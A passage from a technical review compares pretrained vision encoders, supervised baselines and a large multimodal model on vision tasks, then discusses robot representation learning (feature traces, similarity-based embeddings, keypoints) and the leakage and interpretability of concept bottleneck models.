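| Diffusion, clips | 17.4 | 2.8 | 1.26 | 41.5 | 39.3 | 88.6 | 69.7 |

The segmentation score is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover. The camera rotation score is the share of cases in which the predicted change in the camera's orientation is within a fixed tolerance of the true change.

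DINOv2 came first on all six image tasks in the study, three of which appear in the table, and on K700, where appearance often reveals the action. MAE trained on video clips came first on tracking, both measures of camera movement, and SSV2, where movement matters more. The difference is largest for camera rotation, where estimates succeeded in 45.2% of cases with DINOv2 features and 90.7% with clip-trained MAE features.

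The trade-off between invariances described earlier seems to explain part of this result, because DINOv2 learns to match different crops of an image. It can't explain all of it, because JEPA trained on frames does not match crops and did even worse on rotation, at 39.0%. The objectives that require the network to reproduce pixels all scored above 84%, probably because a network can't reproduce an edge in the right place without representing where it was.

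DINOv2 also had the lowest depth error, so the division is not simply between meaning and geometry. Recognising a bed or a wall may be enough to estimate its distance well, whereas measuring a small camera movement requires exact positions in several frames.

In these tests, the MAE encoder gained its geometric information from reconstructing pixels, and most of the extra benefit of video came from an added pretrained module that combines information across frames. Encoders trained on clips came with this module, and the video results in the table include it. Without it, clip-trained MAE fell to 84.4% on rotation, 69.2% on tracking and 39.1% on SSV2. MAE trained on single frames, which never had the module, scored higher on all three.

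Training one network on both objectives reduced the trade-off but did not remove it. Englert and Dubbelman combined DINOv2 with clip-trained MAE and got 81.6% accuracy on camera rotation and 62.7% on ImageNet, which were far above and slightly above DINOv2 alone, respectively. But the combination was still nine points below MAE on rotation and almost six below it on tracking. It also used more data and computation per update than either method alone, because each update processed both single frames and clips.

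The runs in the study had the same number of updates but differed in computation per update, and they took between 144 and 224 GPU-hours. They were also short, using about 1% of the GPU-hours of the original DINOv2. Short training favours objectives that models learn from quickly. MAE, for example, is still improving after 1,600 passes through ImageNet, so its disadvantage in recognition could shrink with longer training.

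### Nine tasks with frozen encoders

*IRIS* (Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues, 2026) compares six published vision transformers with about 300 million parameters each, including one trained with labels, DeiT III. Englert and Dubbelman did not include a network of that kind. DINOv3 (here in a much smaller version), DINOv2 and MAE learned from images alone. SigLIP 2 learned by matching images with captions, and AIMv2 by predicting its input piece by piece. The researchers froze all six and trained a separate head for each of nine tasks. The heads had no hidden layer, so they could do little to compensate for the encoder. Scores are percentages except in the last row.

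| Task | DINOv3 | DINOv2 | SigLIP 2 | MAE | DeiT III | AIMv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, 200 ImageNet classes | 91.5 | 89.7 | 85.9 | 74.2 | 91.9 | 88.3 |
| Semantic segmentation | 54.9 | 47.7 | 43.6 | 30.9 | 38.9 | 34.2 |
| Panoptic segmentation | 53.4 | 47.2 | 41.9 | 35.1 | 43.7 | 36.5 |
| Instance segmentation | 8.8 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 5.6 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| Object detection | 11.4 | 8.5 | 8.8 | 7.0 | 5.1 | 4.0 |
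| Depth | 70.7 | 62.9 | 57.9 | 58.6 | 54.7 | 49.1 |
| Surface orientation | 10.7 | 9.5 | 8.7 | 11.8 | 8.3 | 8.4 |
| Body pose | 87.1 | 87.3 | 86.3 | 87.0 | 84.8 | 79.0 |
| Retrieving pictures of the same landmark | 68.8 | 53.1 | 87.5 | 37.5 | 53.1 | 87.5 |
| Average after rescaling (0 to 1) | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.23 |

DeiT III came first only in classification, where it beat DINOv3 by 0.4 points on classes it had been trained on. It was 16 points behind DINOv3 in semantic segmentation and came last in surface orientation. This is the clearest recent example of a task-specific encoder that does best on its own task and loses when the task changes. Over all nine tasks, though, the label-free encoder MAE did about as badly as DeiT III, and AIMv2, also label-free, did worse.

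MAE led in surface orientation but trailed both DINO encoders in depth, as it had trailed DINOv2 under equal conditions. In both studies, frozen MAE features were also weak for recognition. The studies used different data, network sizes and task heads, so the patterns they share are more trustworthy than any single score.

The averages deserve less weight because, to combine the tasks, Mohan and colleagues gave the worst encoder on each task 0 and the best 1, so an eight-point gap in body pose counts as much as a 50-point gap in retrieval. The retrieval scores are all multiples of 1/32, which suggests that the test used very few images and that one image could change a score by three points. The low scores in detection and instance segmentation probably reflect the very simple heads and small training sets more than the encoders' limits.

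The same researchers also tested partial fine-tuning, in which the early layers stay frozen and small trainable additions adapt the later ones. DINOv3 performed best when the adaptation started about a quarter of the way through the network. Adapting only the last few layers limited how much the model could learn, while adapting all of them could damage useful low-level features. An encoder's result "after fine-tuning" therefore depends on how much of the encoder is adapted.

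### Where simple supervised models keep up

For ordinary photographs and text, few people now train a model from scratch if they can start from a pretrained one. In *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines*, Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) asked whether the same holds for DNA sequences, satellite images and time series. Developers had built more than thirty foundation models (large networks pretrained on broad data) for these three fields, but had often compared them only with each other or with weak supervised models.

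Xu, Gupta and colleagues therefore built stronger baselines trained only on data from the target task. For DNA and satellite images, they started with standard convolutional networks, which slide small filters over the input. One automated search chose the width and spacing of the filters for each task, and a second chose the training settings. They then trained the resulting network from scratch. For time series, they used linear autoregression, a method about a century old that predicts the next value as a weighted sum of earlier ones. Common software uses only about five earlier values, but their version could use several hundred.

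On 18 genomics tasks, the networks found by search averaged 0.761, against 0.725 for the best foundation model. They had at most 10.5 million parameters, while some of their competitors had 2.5 billion. On nine sets of satellite images, they averaged 77.9%, behind the best foundation model's 78.8% but ahead of most others. In forecasting, over seven datasets with four time horizons each, an autoregressive model with 513 parameters had an average error of 0.551, and the foundation models' errors ranged from 0.538 to 0.603.

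Pretraining should help most when labelled data are scarce, so the researchers repeated the comparison with a fifth of the data. One foundation model beat the supervised approach in satellite imaging, one in forecasting and two in genomics. Even with less data, most of the tested models had no advantage that would justify their cost.

The genomics result is harder to interpret because the supervised networks had an architecture search for every task, whereas the foundation models' scores came from earlier publications. Without the search, the two standard networks scored 0.694 and 0.680, below several foundation models. In satellite imaging, the researchers tuned the foundation models themselves, but on older benchmarks they consistently got lower results than the original developers had reported, so the true gap may be larger than one point. The study supports the claim that a well-tuned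 small model remained competitive on standard prediction tasks in these fields, which is narrower than the claim in its title. Xu, Gupta and colleagues also point out that biologists often use genomic models to explore data, a use that the study's benchmarks do not measure.

Later work on time series confirms the finding for forecasting but not for every task. In *When Does Self-Supervised Learning Transfer to Time-Series Tasks?*, Major, Razmadze and Shavit (2026) trained the same eight-layer transformer with seven self-supervised methods and compared the results with an identical network with random weights, either frozen or trained from scratch on the target task. In forecasting, the pretrained network beat the one trained from scratch in only 3 of 35 comparisons. In classification, fine-tuned pretrained networks won 42 of 63. Pretraining helped most clearly in detecting anomalies, such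 as faults in a machine's sensor readings. With a linear probe, the pretrained encoders beat random ones in 19 to 33 of 35 comparisons, depending on the scoring method.

Forecasting may gain so little from an encoder because autoregression already works well. If a weighted sum of past values predicts the next one almost as well as any other method, the raw series is already explicit for that task, and an encoder can add little usable information. Classifying a gesture from sensor readings requires combinations of values that a linear model can't compute, so an encoder can contribute more. But with frozen features and a linear probe, pretrained encoders beat random ones in only 29 of 63 classification comparisons. Their advantage appeared mainly after fine-tuning. Major and colleagues used a small network, and a larger one with more data might do better.

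### GPT-6 Astra and specialist vision models

With the largest general-purpose systems, a user describes the task in words instead of extracting features or training a head. In *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and five other such systems in September 2026 on 55 benchmarks grouped into 34 visual capabilities. Where possible, they compared the scores with those of models built for the task. The table shows a selection of the results. Higher is better except for the two errors.

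| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Specialist model |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting objects in an image | 89.1 | 78.4 |
| Outlining objects in an image | 81.3 | 77.0 |
| Finding an event in a video | 38.6 | 35.9 |
| Placing 3D boxes around objects | 17.3 | 16.8 |
| Locating structures in 3D medical scans | 73.9 | 59.4 |
| Locating body joints | 75.2 | 83.6 |
| Outlining objects throughout a video | 84.5 | 91.0 |
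| Estimating depth (error) | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Reconstructing a 3D scene (error) | 1.40 | 0.61 |
| Restoring damaged images (decibels) | 17.7 | 30.7 |
| Locating findings in 2D medical images | 61.5 | 81.8 |
| Identifying cells and tissue under a microscope | 23.8 | 57.1 |
| Outlining objects in satellite images | 26.4 | 75.5 |

GPT-6 Astra matches or beats specialist models at finding and outlining objects, which had long required dedicated models. It also scores higher than humans at reading documents and charts and at solving math problems with diagrams. Specialist models remain ahead on tasks that require exact distances, accuracy in every pixel, consistency across a whole video, or rare expert knowledge. In microscope images, for example, GPT-6 Astra can locate cell nuclei accurately but often gets their type wrong. When it brightened a dark photograph of a bowling alley, the result showed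 five pins instead of the original four.

Some of the apparent victories are over general-purpose models rather than specialists. In finding a described object in a 3D scene, all six systems beat the reference model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is an older general-purpose system. People score 95.0 on this task, compared with 73.8 for GPT-6 Astra. The reference for answering medical questions is also a general-purpose model, but the references for detection, segmentation and 3D boxes are specialists.

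Generality also varies widely between systems. All six accept the same instructions, but on body joints the second-best scored 52.5 and the weakest 19.6. More reasoning helped with some tasks, including 3D boxes, but the highest settings cost up to 13 times as much as the lowest.

These results are weaker evidence about representations than a comparison of frozen encoders would be. GPT-6 Astra can only answer in words, coordinates or program code, which the researchers convert into masks and depth maps. A low depth score may therefore mean that the system can't express a precise map in these formats, even if a probe could recover one from its internal features. A high score need not come from task-agnostic learning either, because the system's broad training probably included many of these tasks.

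### Separating objective, data and scale

No comparison described here isolates the effect of labels in current encoders. Englert and Dubbelman matched the data but tested only self-supervised objectives. Mohan and colleagues included a supervised encoder but used published models trained on different data, so DINOv3's lead could come from its objective, its images or both. A direct test would involve training one architecture on the same images with and without labels, using equal computation and tuning, and evaluating both versions with every protocol from nearest neighbours to full fine-tuning.

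Differences caused by architecture can be mistaken for effects of the training objective. Methods that reconstruct images usually do relatively better after fine-tuning, while contrastive methods do relatively better with a linear probe. After accounting for network type, Marks and colleagues attributed most of this difference to architecture, since reconstruction methods usually train vision transformers and many contrastive methods used ResNets.

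The choice of training images also matters. Kotar and colleagues trained encoders on equally large sets of object photographs, scenes, video frames and indoor views. On each of four tasks they chose to match these sets, the best encoder was one trained on similar images. An encoder trained on a quarter of each set did not excel at every task, so a more varied set of the same size did not make up for having fewer relevant images.

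How well a supervised network transfers also depends on its training objective. Kornblith and colleagues compared nine objectives that used the same labels and found large differences in transfer, so a self-supervised encoder could easily beat one supervised network and only match another.

Comparing self-supervised and task-trained models trained on the same images shows which training objective makes better use of them. But it removes the main practical advantage of learning without labels, which is the ability to use far more images, as DINOv2 did with 142 million. Someone choosing an encoder today needs a comparison of the best available models, whatever their training data, on a task close to their own.

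## Do robots learn better from named features or from general-purpose ones?

A robot usually has to learn from far fewer examples than an image classifier, because somebody has to guide it through every demonstration. It therefore gains a lot from a representation that leaves it little to learn, such as the mug's tilt and its distance from the laptop. But if the user also cares about how close the arm comes to people's faces, the robot can't learn that preference from those two features, however many demonstrations it gets.

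Much of the research on this choice concerns reward learning. The robot uses demonstrations, corrections or comparisons to estimate a reward function, which scores situations by how much a person likes them, and then plans movements with a high total score. In imitation learning, the robot instead copies the person's actions directly. Either way, the robot can learn only the preferences that its representation can express.

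### What a robot's representation should contain

People also simplify what they see. Somebody watching a robot carry coffee attends to a few things, such as the tilt of the mug, and ignores the grain of the table. In their survey, Bobu and colleagues ask how well a robot's representation matches this human one. It should hold everything that matters to the person, leave out what doesn't, take little human effort to teach, and be possible to explain. They express the match between the robot's representation φ_R and the person's representation φ_H as

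ψ(φ_R, φ_H) = −min over F of Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R(o_R) − φ_H(o_H)‖² − λ·dim(Φ_R).

Here o_R and o_H are the robot's and the person's observations of the same events, such as camera images for the robot and sight and hearing for the person. The matrix F translates the robot's vector into the person's, and the minimum is taken over all such matrices. The sum is of the squared translation errors over all possible sequences of events. In the last term, dim(Φ_R) is the number of components in the robot's vector, and λ is a penalty per component that the designer sets.

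The translation has to be linear because learning a more complex one would take many labels from the person. Each column of F is therefore a linear probe for one thing the person cares about. The first term measures how explicitly, in the neuroscientists' sense, the robot's representation encodes human concepts.

Suppose the person cares about the mug's tilt and its distance from the laptop in centimetres. If the robot stores the tilt and the distance in inches, F only has to convert the units, so the translation error is zero and the penalty for the two components is 2λ. If it stores only the tilt, no F can recover the distance. Storing the coordinates of the mug and the laptop also scores badly, because no weighted sum of them gives the distance.

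The formula has no term for interpretability. Bobu and colleagues argue that a good translation provides it with little extra work, because the robot can show the person examples labelled with the translated values. The formula also uses the number of components as a crude measure of irrelevance, so it penalizes a vector of 768 numbers that all concern the mug more than a pair consisting of the mug's tilt and the brightness of the laptop's screen. Nobody can observe φ_H directly, so experiments have to replace it with features that the researchers chose.

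The survey applies the four requirements to raw observations, feature sets, embeddings (learned vectors) and graphs.

| Representation | Is it complete? | Number of components | How easily can a robot recover what matters to the person? | Can people interpret it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw observations | Yes, if the sensors capture enough | Very large | With difficulty | No |
| Feature set | May lack features | One per feature | Easily if complete | Yes |
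| Embedding learned without human labels | May separate the wrong factors | Small, set by the designer | Easily if it separates the right factors | Perhaps the designer can |
| Embedding learned with human labels | More likely to hold what matters | Small, set by the designer | Easily if it holds what matters | Perhaps the designer can |
| Graph | May lack objects or relations | Relations grow with the square of the number of objects | Easily if complete and not too large | Yes |

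Few experiments support this table. The survey cites three studies that measure alignment, none of which includes graphs. Its first author led two of them. In the third, by Tucker and colleagues, an embedding trained on both human task data and self-supervised tasks was up to 60% better aligned than raw observations.

### Teaching one feature at a time

A single demonstration of keeping a cup away from a laptop has several possible explanations. The person may want to protect the laptop, always hold cups upright, or just like curved paths. A robot that learns from raw observations needs many varied demonstrations to rule out the wrong ones. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) let the person teach the features first and then the task.

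To teach closeness to the laptop, the person places the robot's arm above the laptop and leads it away until the distance feels comfortable. This movement is a feature trace. The feature must fall steadily along it, so every earlier position has a higher value than every later one. A neural network φ with a single output learns from these pairs. It gives the probability that position s has a higher value than position s′ as

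P(s ≻ s′) = exp(φ(s)) / [exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′))],

and training raises this probability whenever s came first. A second part of the loss gives the starting points of all traces the same high value and the end points the same low one. A trace of 100 positions contains 4,950 ordered pairs, so ten traces provide 49,500 comparisons. The person never has to put a number on anything, which people do unreliably.

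A neural network computes the feature, but the feature is still explicit because the person who taught it can name and check it. Once the robot has all the features, the reward is a weighted sum of them, and a few demonstrations are enough to estimate the weights.

The survey by Bobu and colleagues reports that feature sets taught this way had a third of the alignment error of raw observations. When the features were noisy, the two errors were comparable. Experts who guided a real arm taught good features, but features taught in a simulator were noisier, especially when novices taught them. The novices had to teach online because of the pandemic, so the result may underestimate how well they could teach with a real arm.

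Noise is so harmful because the reward depends only on the taught features. If the network has learned the wrong boundary around the laptop, more demonstrations can change how much weight that boundary has in the reward, but not where it lies. A robot that learns from raw observations can in principle correct such a mistake with more data.

A missing feature is easier to add if the robot can detect that it is missing. When a person pushes the robot's arm to correct it, the robot calculates the smallest push that would have changed its known features in the same way. If the actual push was much larger, the person was probably correcting for something those features don't capture, and the robot asks for traces of a new feature. But an inexperienced person may push inefficiently by accident. *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (Bobu and Peng, 2022) describes telling a missing feature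 from human error as an open problem.

### Learning from judgements of similarity

People can't always divide what they care about into features they can teach separately. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) therefore show a person three robot movements and ask which two are most alike. Two movements that stay close to the table and far from the laptop count as similar even if they follow different routes. The person doesn't have to decide whether the robot should avoid the laptop or approach it, so the same answers can be used for tasks with opposite goals.

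An encoder φ turns each movement ξ into a vector, and the distance between two movements is d(ξ₁, ξ₂) = ‖φ(ξ₁) − φ(ξ₂)‖². Training uses the triplet loss

L(A, P, N) = max(d(A, P) − d(A, N) + α, 0),

where A is a reference movement, P a similar one, N a dissimilar one and α a margin. If α is 1 and the distances from A to P and N are 2 and 5, the loss is zero. If they are 2 and 2.5, the loss is 0.5, so training moves P closer to A and N further away. Either of the two movements that the person picked can serve as the reference, so the total loss for one answer is L(P₁, P₂, N) + L(P₂, P₁, N).

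SIRL resembles contrastive self-supervised learning, except that a person, rather than the designer's augmentations, determines which inputs count as alike. The resulting embedding is implicit, because its components have no names, and task-agnostic, but it is not self-supervised.

The researchers tested SIRL in two simulated environments, each with four features that the simulated person cared about and the robot did not know. GridRobot is a 5-by-5 grid in which each movement is represented by 19 input numbers. Its features are the distances to a laptop and two obstacles, and the angle at which the robot holds its load. JacoRobot simulates an arm with seven joints, and each movement is represented by 2,037 input numbers. Its features are the height above the table, whether the hand is upright, the horizontal distance from the laptop, and the distance from a person.

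They compared SIRL with four alternatives:

- A VAE learned without human input by compressing and reconstructing movements.
- A multi-task network learned the preferences of 10 or 50 simulated people, with shared early layers.
- A single-preference network learned from one simulated person who gave all four features equal weight.
- A random network had no training at all.

SIRL and the two preference-based methods received equal numbers of human answers, from 100 to 1,000. A linear probe predicted the four true features more accurately from SIRL's representation than from any alternative in GridRobot and, with enough answers, in JacoRobot. The robot then learned 20 new reward functions from 10 to 190 preference comparisons each. With 1,000 similarity answers, SIRL did best in both environments. With only 100, it did no better than a random network in JacoRobot. Pretraining the encoder with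 the VAE improved that result, but only to the VAE's own level.

The VAE performed about as well as the other alternatives in GridRobot but much worse in JacoRobot, probably because reconstructing 2,037 correlated numbers has little to do with the four that matter. More surprisingly, the random network often beat the networks trained on preferences. A person who wants the robot close to the laptop because the mug is empty may never reveal a concern for the table, so a network trained on such answers can discard information about the table's height. In GridRobot, training on answers from 50 simulated people produced a worse embedding than training on answers from 10, because each of the 50 could answer only a fifth as many questions.

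SIRL's advantage was much smaller with real people. Ten participants each answered 100 similarity questions about a version of JacoRobot with only two features, height above the table and distance from the laptop. The embedding trained on their combined answers predicted the two features about twice as accurately as a random network, and it predicted the participants' preferences modestly better (p = 0.025). The result was about the same when the researchers tested the embedding on the preferences of a participant whose similarity answers they had left out of training (p = 0.043), which suggests that one group's answers can serve other users.

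The task was harder for real participants than for simulated ones because real participants had to judge three-dimensional movements on a flat screen, and because some didn't know what to answer when two movements matched in height but not in distance. The researchers told participants in advance which two features mattered, so the study didn't show that SIRL can discover features that people have never put into words.

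The user study compared SIRL only with a random network, so the evidence that SIRL beats self-supervised learning comes entirely from simulation. The self-supervised model there was a small VAE that received coordinates instead of images. Bobu and colleagues see the two approaches as complementary. Self-supervised training could remove many irrelevant details without human labels, and similarity judgements could then refine the result.

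### Thirteen frozen encoders for one robot model

*What Visual Representations Do World Action Models Need?* (2026) compares large pretrained encoders in world action models, which predict the next stretch of video and the robot's actions together. These models start from a video generator whose built-in VAE learned to reconstruct images, a task that doesn't require emphasising what a robot needs. The researchers added the features of one frozen encoder at a time and trained each version on the same 1,712 demonstrations of 40 simulated tasks.

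The model without an added encoder already succeeded in 97.9% of undisturbed episodes, so the main test used seven kinds of disturbance, with 10,030 episodes for each of three random seeds. The table gives the percentage of successful episodes for two of the nine general-purpose encoders and all four specialised ones.

| Disturbance | No added encoder | DINOv3 (general) | VideoMAE V2 (general) | SAM 3 (outlining objects) | VGGT-Ω (3D geometry) | HRP (hands and contact) | DynaFLIP (3D motion) |
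|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 51.2 | 64.2 | 53.6 | 57.8 | 62.4 | 52.6 | 55.2 |
| Robot | 77.8 | 82.5 | 81.4 | 80.8 | 78.8 | 77.8 | 83.1 |
| Instruction | 91.1 | 93.8 | 91.3 | 93.7 | 92.7 | 91.9 | 92.3 |
| Lighting | 94.3 | 98.5 | 95.4 | 95.6 | 95.8 | 96.9 | 93.9 |
| Background | 62.0 | 83.9 | 68.0 | 75.3 | 75.7 | 82.2 | 69.9 |
| Noise | 66.6 | 86.0 | 73.1 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 81.2 | 77.5 |
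| Layout | 82.4 | 83.6 | 82.7 | 82.4 | 82.5 | 82.4 | 82.1 |
| All | 74.7 | 84.0 | 77.5 | 80.6 | 80.6 | 79.8 | 78.8 |

DINOv3 raised the success rate from 74.7% to 84.0%, mostly by improving results when backgrounds changed, images were noisy or cameras moved. General-purpose encoders averaged 82.2% and specialised ones 80.0%. Even when the camera moved, where knowledge of 3D geometry should help, DINOv3 scored slightly higher than VGGT-Ω. The researchers recommend a general-purpose encoder as the default.

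The evidence supports adding a strong encoder more than it supports choosing a general-purpose one. VideoMAE V2, a general-purpose encoder that learns by reconstructing hidden parts of videos, had the lowest total of the 13 encoders. A general-purpose encoder came first for every kind of disturbance, but there were nine of them and only four specialised ones. The researchers also trained only one model for each configuration, so the three seeds do not measure variation between training runs.

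The gap also depends on how the model receives the features. The 82.2% and 80.0% come from channel-wise concatenation, which attaches the features to the model's own image code at each position and makes the model predict both for future frames. The researchers also tested four other methods. Their detailed results, averaged by group, are as follows.

| Method of adding the features | General-purpose (9) | Specialised (4) |
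|---|---|---|
| Attached to the image code at each position | 82.2 | 80.0 |
| Predicted by a separate part of the network | 76.4 | 76.4 |
| Used only as a training target for the model's internal states | 76.2 | 76.1 |
| Consulted by the part that chooses actions | 74.7 | 74.7 |
| Added as a separate sequence of inputs | 71.8 | 74.5 |

Only the first method favours general-purpose encoders. The specialised group leads in the last row only because one encoder, V-JEPA 2.1, did poorly at 49.5%. Without it, the two groups are level. The choice of method therefore mattered more than the choice of encoder group.

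DINOv3 seems to help mainly by giving the model something useful to predict. The model succeeded in 76.5% of episodes when it received DINOv3's features for the current image but did not predict future ones, and in 81.9% when it predicted future features without receiving the current ones. The second result is close to the 84.0% it reached when it did both.

Additional encoders brought smaller gains. DINOv3 combined with V-JEPA 2.1 and UniTok, which learns from both reconstruction and captions, reached 87.3%. But adding C-RADIOv4, which had learned partly by imitating DINOv3, lowered DINOv3's result to 78.6%. With the three-encoder combination, a real robot completed each of three tasks ten percentage points more often than without it, or two more times in 20 trials. In a fourth task, it swept up 66.7% of the debris, compared with 48.3% without the combination.

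These results don't settle whether named features are better, because the study only compares implicit representations with one another. The specialised encoders were built for a visual skill, such as outlining objects, rather than for the robot's task, and their outputs were unnamed vectors like DINOv3's. None of the models received a named quantity such as the distance from the mug to the laptop.

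### Keypoints as explicit structure

Keypoints provide a more direct test because each one is a position with a known meaning. In their five-task experiments, Lips and colleagues compared keypoints with ordinary colour images and with depth maps combined with object masks. The overall averages hide large differences between conditions, so the table shows the percentage of successful trials in each condition. The last two rows cover only the pen pickup and computer mouse placement tasks.

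| Condition | Colour images | Keypoints | Depth and masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar objects and scene | 74 | 88 | 80 |
| New objects | 56 | 68 | 74 |
| New background and extra objects | 10 | 70 | 66 |
| Objects turned by up to 30° | 52 | 77 | 77 |
| Objects turned by up to 180° | 47 | 35 | 70 |

Changing the scene made the colour-image policy almost useless, while the keypoint policy still succeeded in 70% of trials. A keypoint policy never receives the tabletop's colour, so it can't learn to depend on that colour. But when objects could face any direction, the keypoint policy's success rate fell from 77% to 35%, below that of the colour-image policy. The task still needed the same keypoints, but the pretrained encoders that located them often failed on rotated objects.

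Adding even a little irrelevant information to keypoints can undo their benefit. When each keypoint also came with scores for how well it matched the reference points, success on two tasks fell from 85% to 7%. Lips and colleagues suspect that the policy memorised the scores instead of using the positions. This fits the survey's requirement that a representation leave out irrelevant information.

Poorly located keypoints can also be worse than none. In simulations by von Hartz and colleagues, a robot with a camera on its wrist had to lift the lid off a saucepan. A network trained end to end on images succeeded in 93% of episodes, and a policy given the true keypoint positions succeeded in 95%. With keypoints from an earlier method, which loses track of points when the camera moves closer, the success rate was 35%. With the researchers' improved method, which also combines evidence over time,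 it was 98%. On a real robot, the policy using the improved method picked up an object in all 50 trials, while the end-to-end network succeeded in 4%.

Features taught by novices and keypoints located by a weak encoder both give the policy a few numbers with clear meanings. When those numbers are wrong, the policy fails because it has no other source of information. But their clear meanings make errors easier to spot. For example, a person can see on the image that a keypoint has landed on the wrong part of a shoe.

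None of these keypoint experiments included a competing policy that used frozen features from a large general-purpose encoder. The results show that explicit structure can beat learning from images when there are a few dozen demonstrations, but they don't show that it would beat using DINOv3's features directly.

### Who does the work?

The approaches also differ in who provides the missing knowledge. With feature traces, the user has to provide new traces for every new feature. SIRL divides the work among a group, whose similarity judgements can then serve people who never took part. But in the user study, its embedding needed 1,000 answers for just two features, and a household robot would have to represent many more.

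In self-supervised learning, the designer must instead find suitable pretext tasks, such as predicting how a scene changes when the robot moves. If the designer chooses badly, as with the VAE in JacoRobot, the representation is easy to obtain but of little help.

A third option is to replace human labels with large amounts of robot data. In *KETO*, Qin, Fang and colleagues (2019) trained a robot to find three keypoints on a tool: where to grip it, which part should touch the target, and in which direction to apply force. The robot tried its own guesses in simulation and learned from those that worked. Nobody marked the points by hand, but people still had to define the three kinds of point and specify the target for each task. The method also needed about 100,000 examples and a separate network for each of its three tasks.

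More recent methods try to remove the remaining manual steps. *KEYGEN* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) learns 3D keypoints for a whole category of objects without human annotation, and its policy works on objects of new shapes and sizes. *AFFORD2ACT* (2025) uses a pretrained model to suggest the keypoints, and the policy receives only a small set of 2D positions. *MatchingPolicy* (2026) argues that fixed keypoints make it harder for a policy to adapt to new situations, so it generates new ones based on how visible they are and how confidently it can match them.

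The keypoints of Lips and colleagues required only a few marks from the user because other organisations had already trained the encoders that find them. The choice of encoder still mattered. On two tasks, with the simplest matching method, the keypoint policy succeeded in 85% of trials with an encoder called RADIOv2.5, 73% with DINOv3 and 62% with DIFT, which takes its features from an image generator. A general-purpose encoder is expensive to train, but it is trained once for all users, whereas every task needs new marks and 50 new demonstrations. For a robot with one fixed job, making a few marks is worth the effort because it gives the policy inputs that people can check. If the jobs change every week, the demonstrations soon take far more work than the marks, and keypoints save effort only to the extent that they reduce the number of demonstrations.

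## What does each kind of representation cost in interpretability?

When a robot places a keypoint on the wrong part of a shoe, anyone looking at the image can see the mistake. But seeing it doesn't tell them how the robot will move, or whether dragging the point to the right place would fix the movement. People who call a component of a representation interpretable may mean any of three things:

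- Naming: a person can say what the component stands for.
- Prediction: a person who knows the component's value can work out what the system will do.
- Correction: a person can repair a wrong output by changing the component.

A component can offer one of these without the others. For instance, if a probe finds the distance to the laptop in a vector but the policy ignores that distance, a person can name the quantity but can't use it to predict or correct the robot's movements.

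### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model should allow all three. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived this older idea for modern networks. An encoder g first turns an image x into a short list of scores, one for each concept. A concept is a property that a person can name and check, such as "has bone spurs". A second function f then computes the answer y from these scores alone. Training therefore requires labels for every concept as well as for the answer.

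Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts:

- In independent training, g learns to predict the concepts from images, while f learns to predict the answer from the true concept labels.
- In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from the scores that g produces.
- In joint training, both learn at once by minimising the error in the answer plus λ times the total error in the concepts. A small λ puts the answer first.

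One task was to grade arthritis severity from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts that radiologists had assessed. The other was to identify 200 species in 11,788 photographs of birds, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour. The knee errors in the table are root-mean-square errors. The standard network was not trained to predict concepts, so its concept errors come from linear probes.

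| Model | Knee, severity | Knee, concepts | Birds, wrong species | Birds, wrong concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays, and the sequential model matched the standard network there with about a quarter of the training data. The bottleneck raised the error on the bird images by between 2.4 and 6.8 percentage points.

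To imitate a radiologist correcting the model, the researchers replaced predicted concepts with their true values. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the severity error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model did best when all ten were correct, because its second part was trained on true values. But in a joint knee model with a λ of 0.01, correct values made the predictions slightly worse, because training had put so much weight on predicting severity that the components no longer matched the concepts they were named after.

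### How concept scores leak information

Even accurate concept scores can carry information that their names don't suggest. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a network to give handwritten digits two scores, "is 4" and "is 5". A second network then used these scores to predict whether each digit was odd or even. The data contained equal numbers of odd and even digits but no 4s or 5s, so the true value of both concepts was always "no". Predictions based only on the true values would be right 50% of the time, but the second network was right 69% of the time.

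The extra information came from the exact size of the scores. A score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between 4s and other digits, so it also carries some information about where the image lies among the rest. The "is 4" score had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction of variation in the images, and that direction alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy. The concept network was trained before the odd-or-even task was introduced, so sequential training does not keep this extra information out of the scores.

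Researchers call this effect leakage. Soft models pass on the scores as probabilities, while hard models round them to yes or no. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as I(y; ĉ | c), the information that the soft scores ĉ provide about the answer y beyond what the hard values c provide.

Missing concepts make leakage worse. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the task was to predict whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the model was trained with concept labels for only two of them. A network given the true values of those two concepts reached an AUROC of 0.875. (AUROC is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one.) The jointly trained bottleneck model reached 0.999 because its two concept scores also contained information about the third number.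 Someone who read the first score as "the first number is positive" would misunderstand what information the model was using.

### How much of the accuracy comes from the concepts?

Researchers still use the CUB bird photographs as their main test for concept bottleneck models. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) found that the concept labels can't explain the reported results. The best classifier given only each photograph's true concept labels identified the species in 37.5% of photographs, while published bottleneck models exceed 70%. Only one person annotated each photograph, so the labels are noisy and 37.5% is not a strict ceiling.

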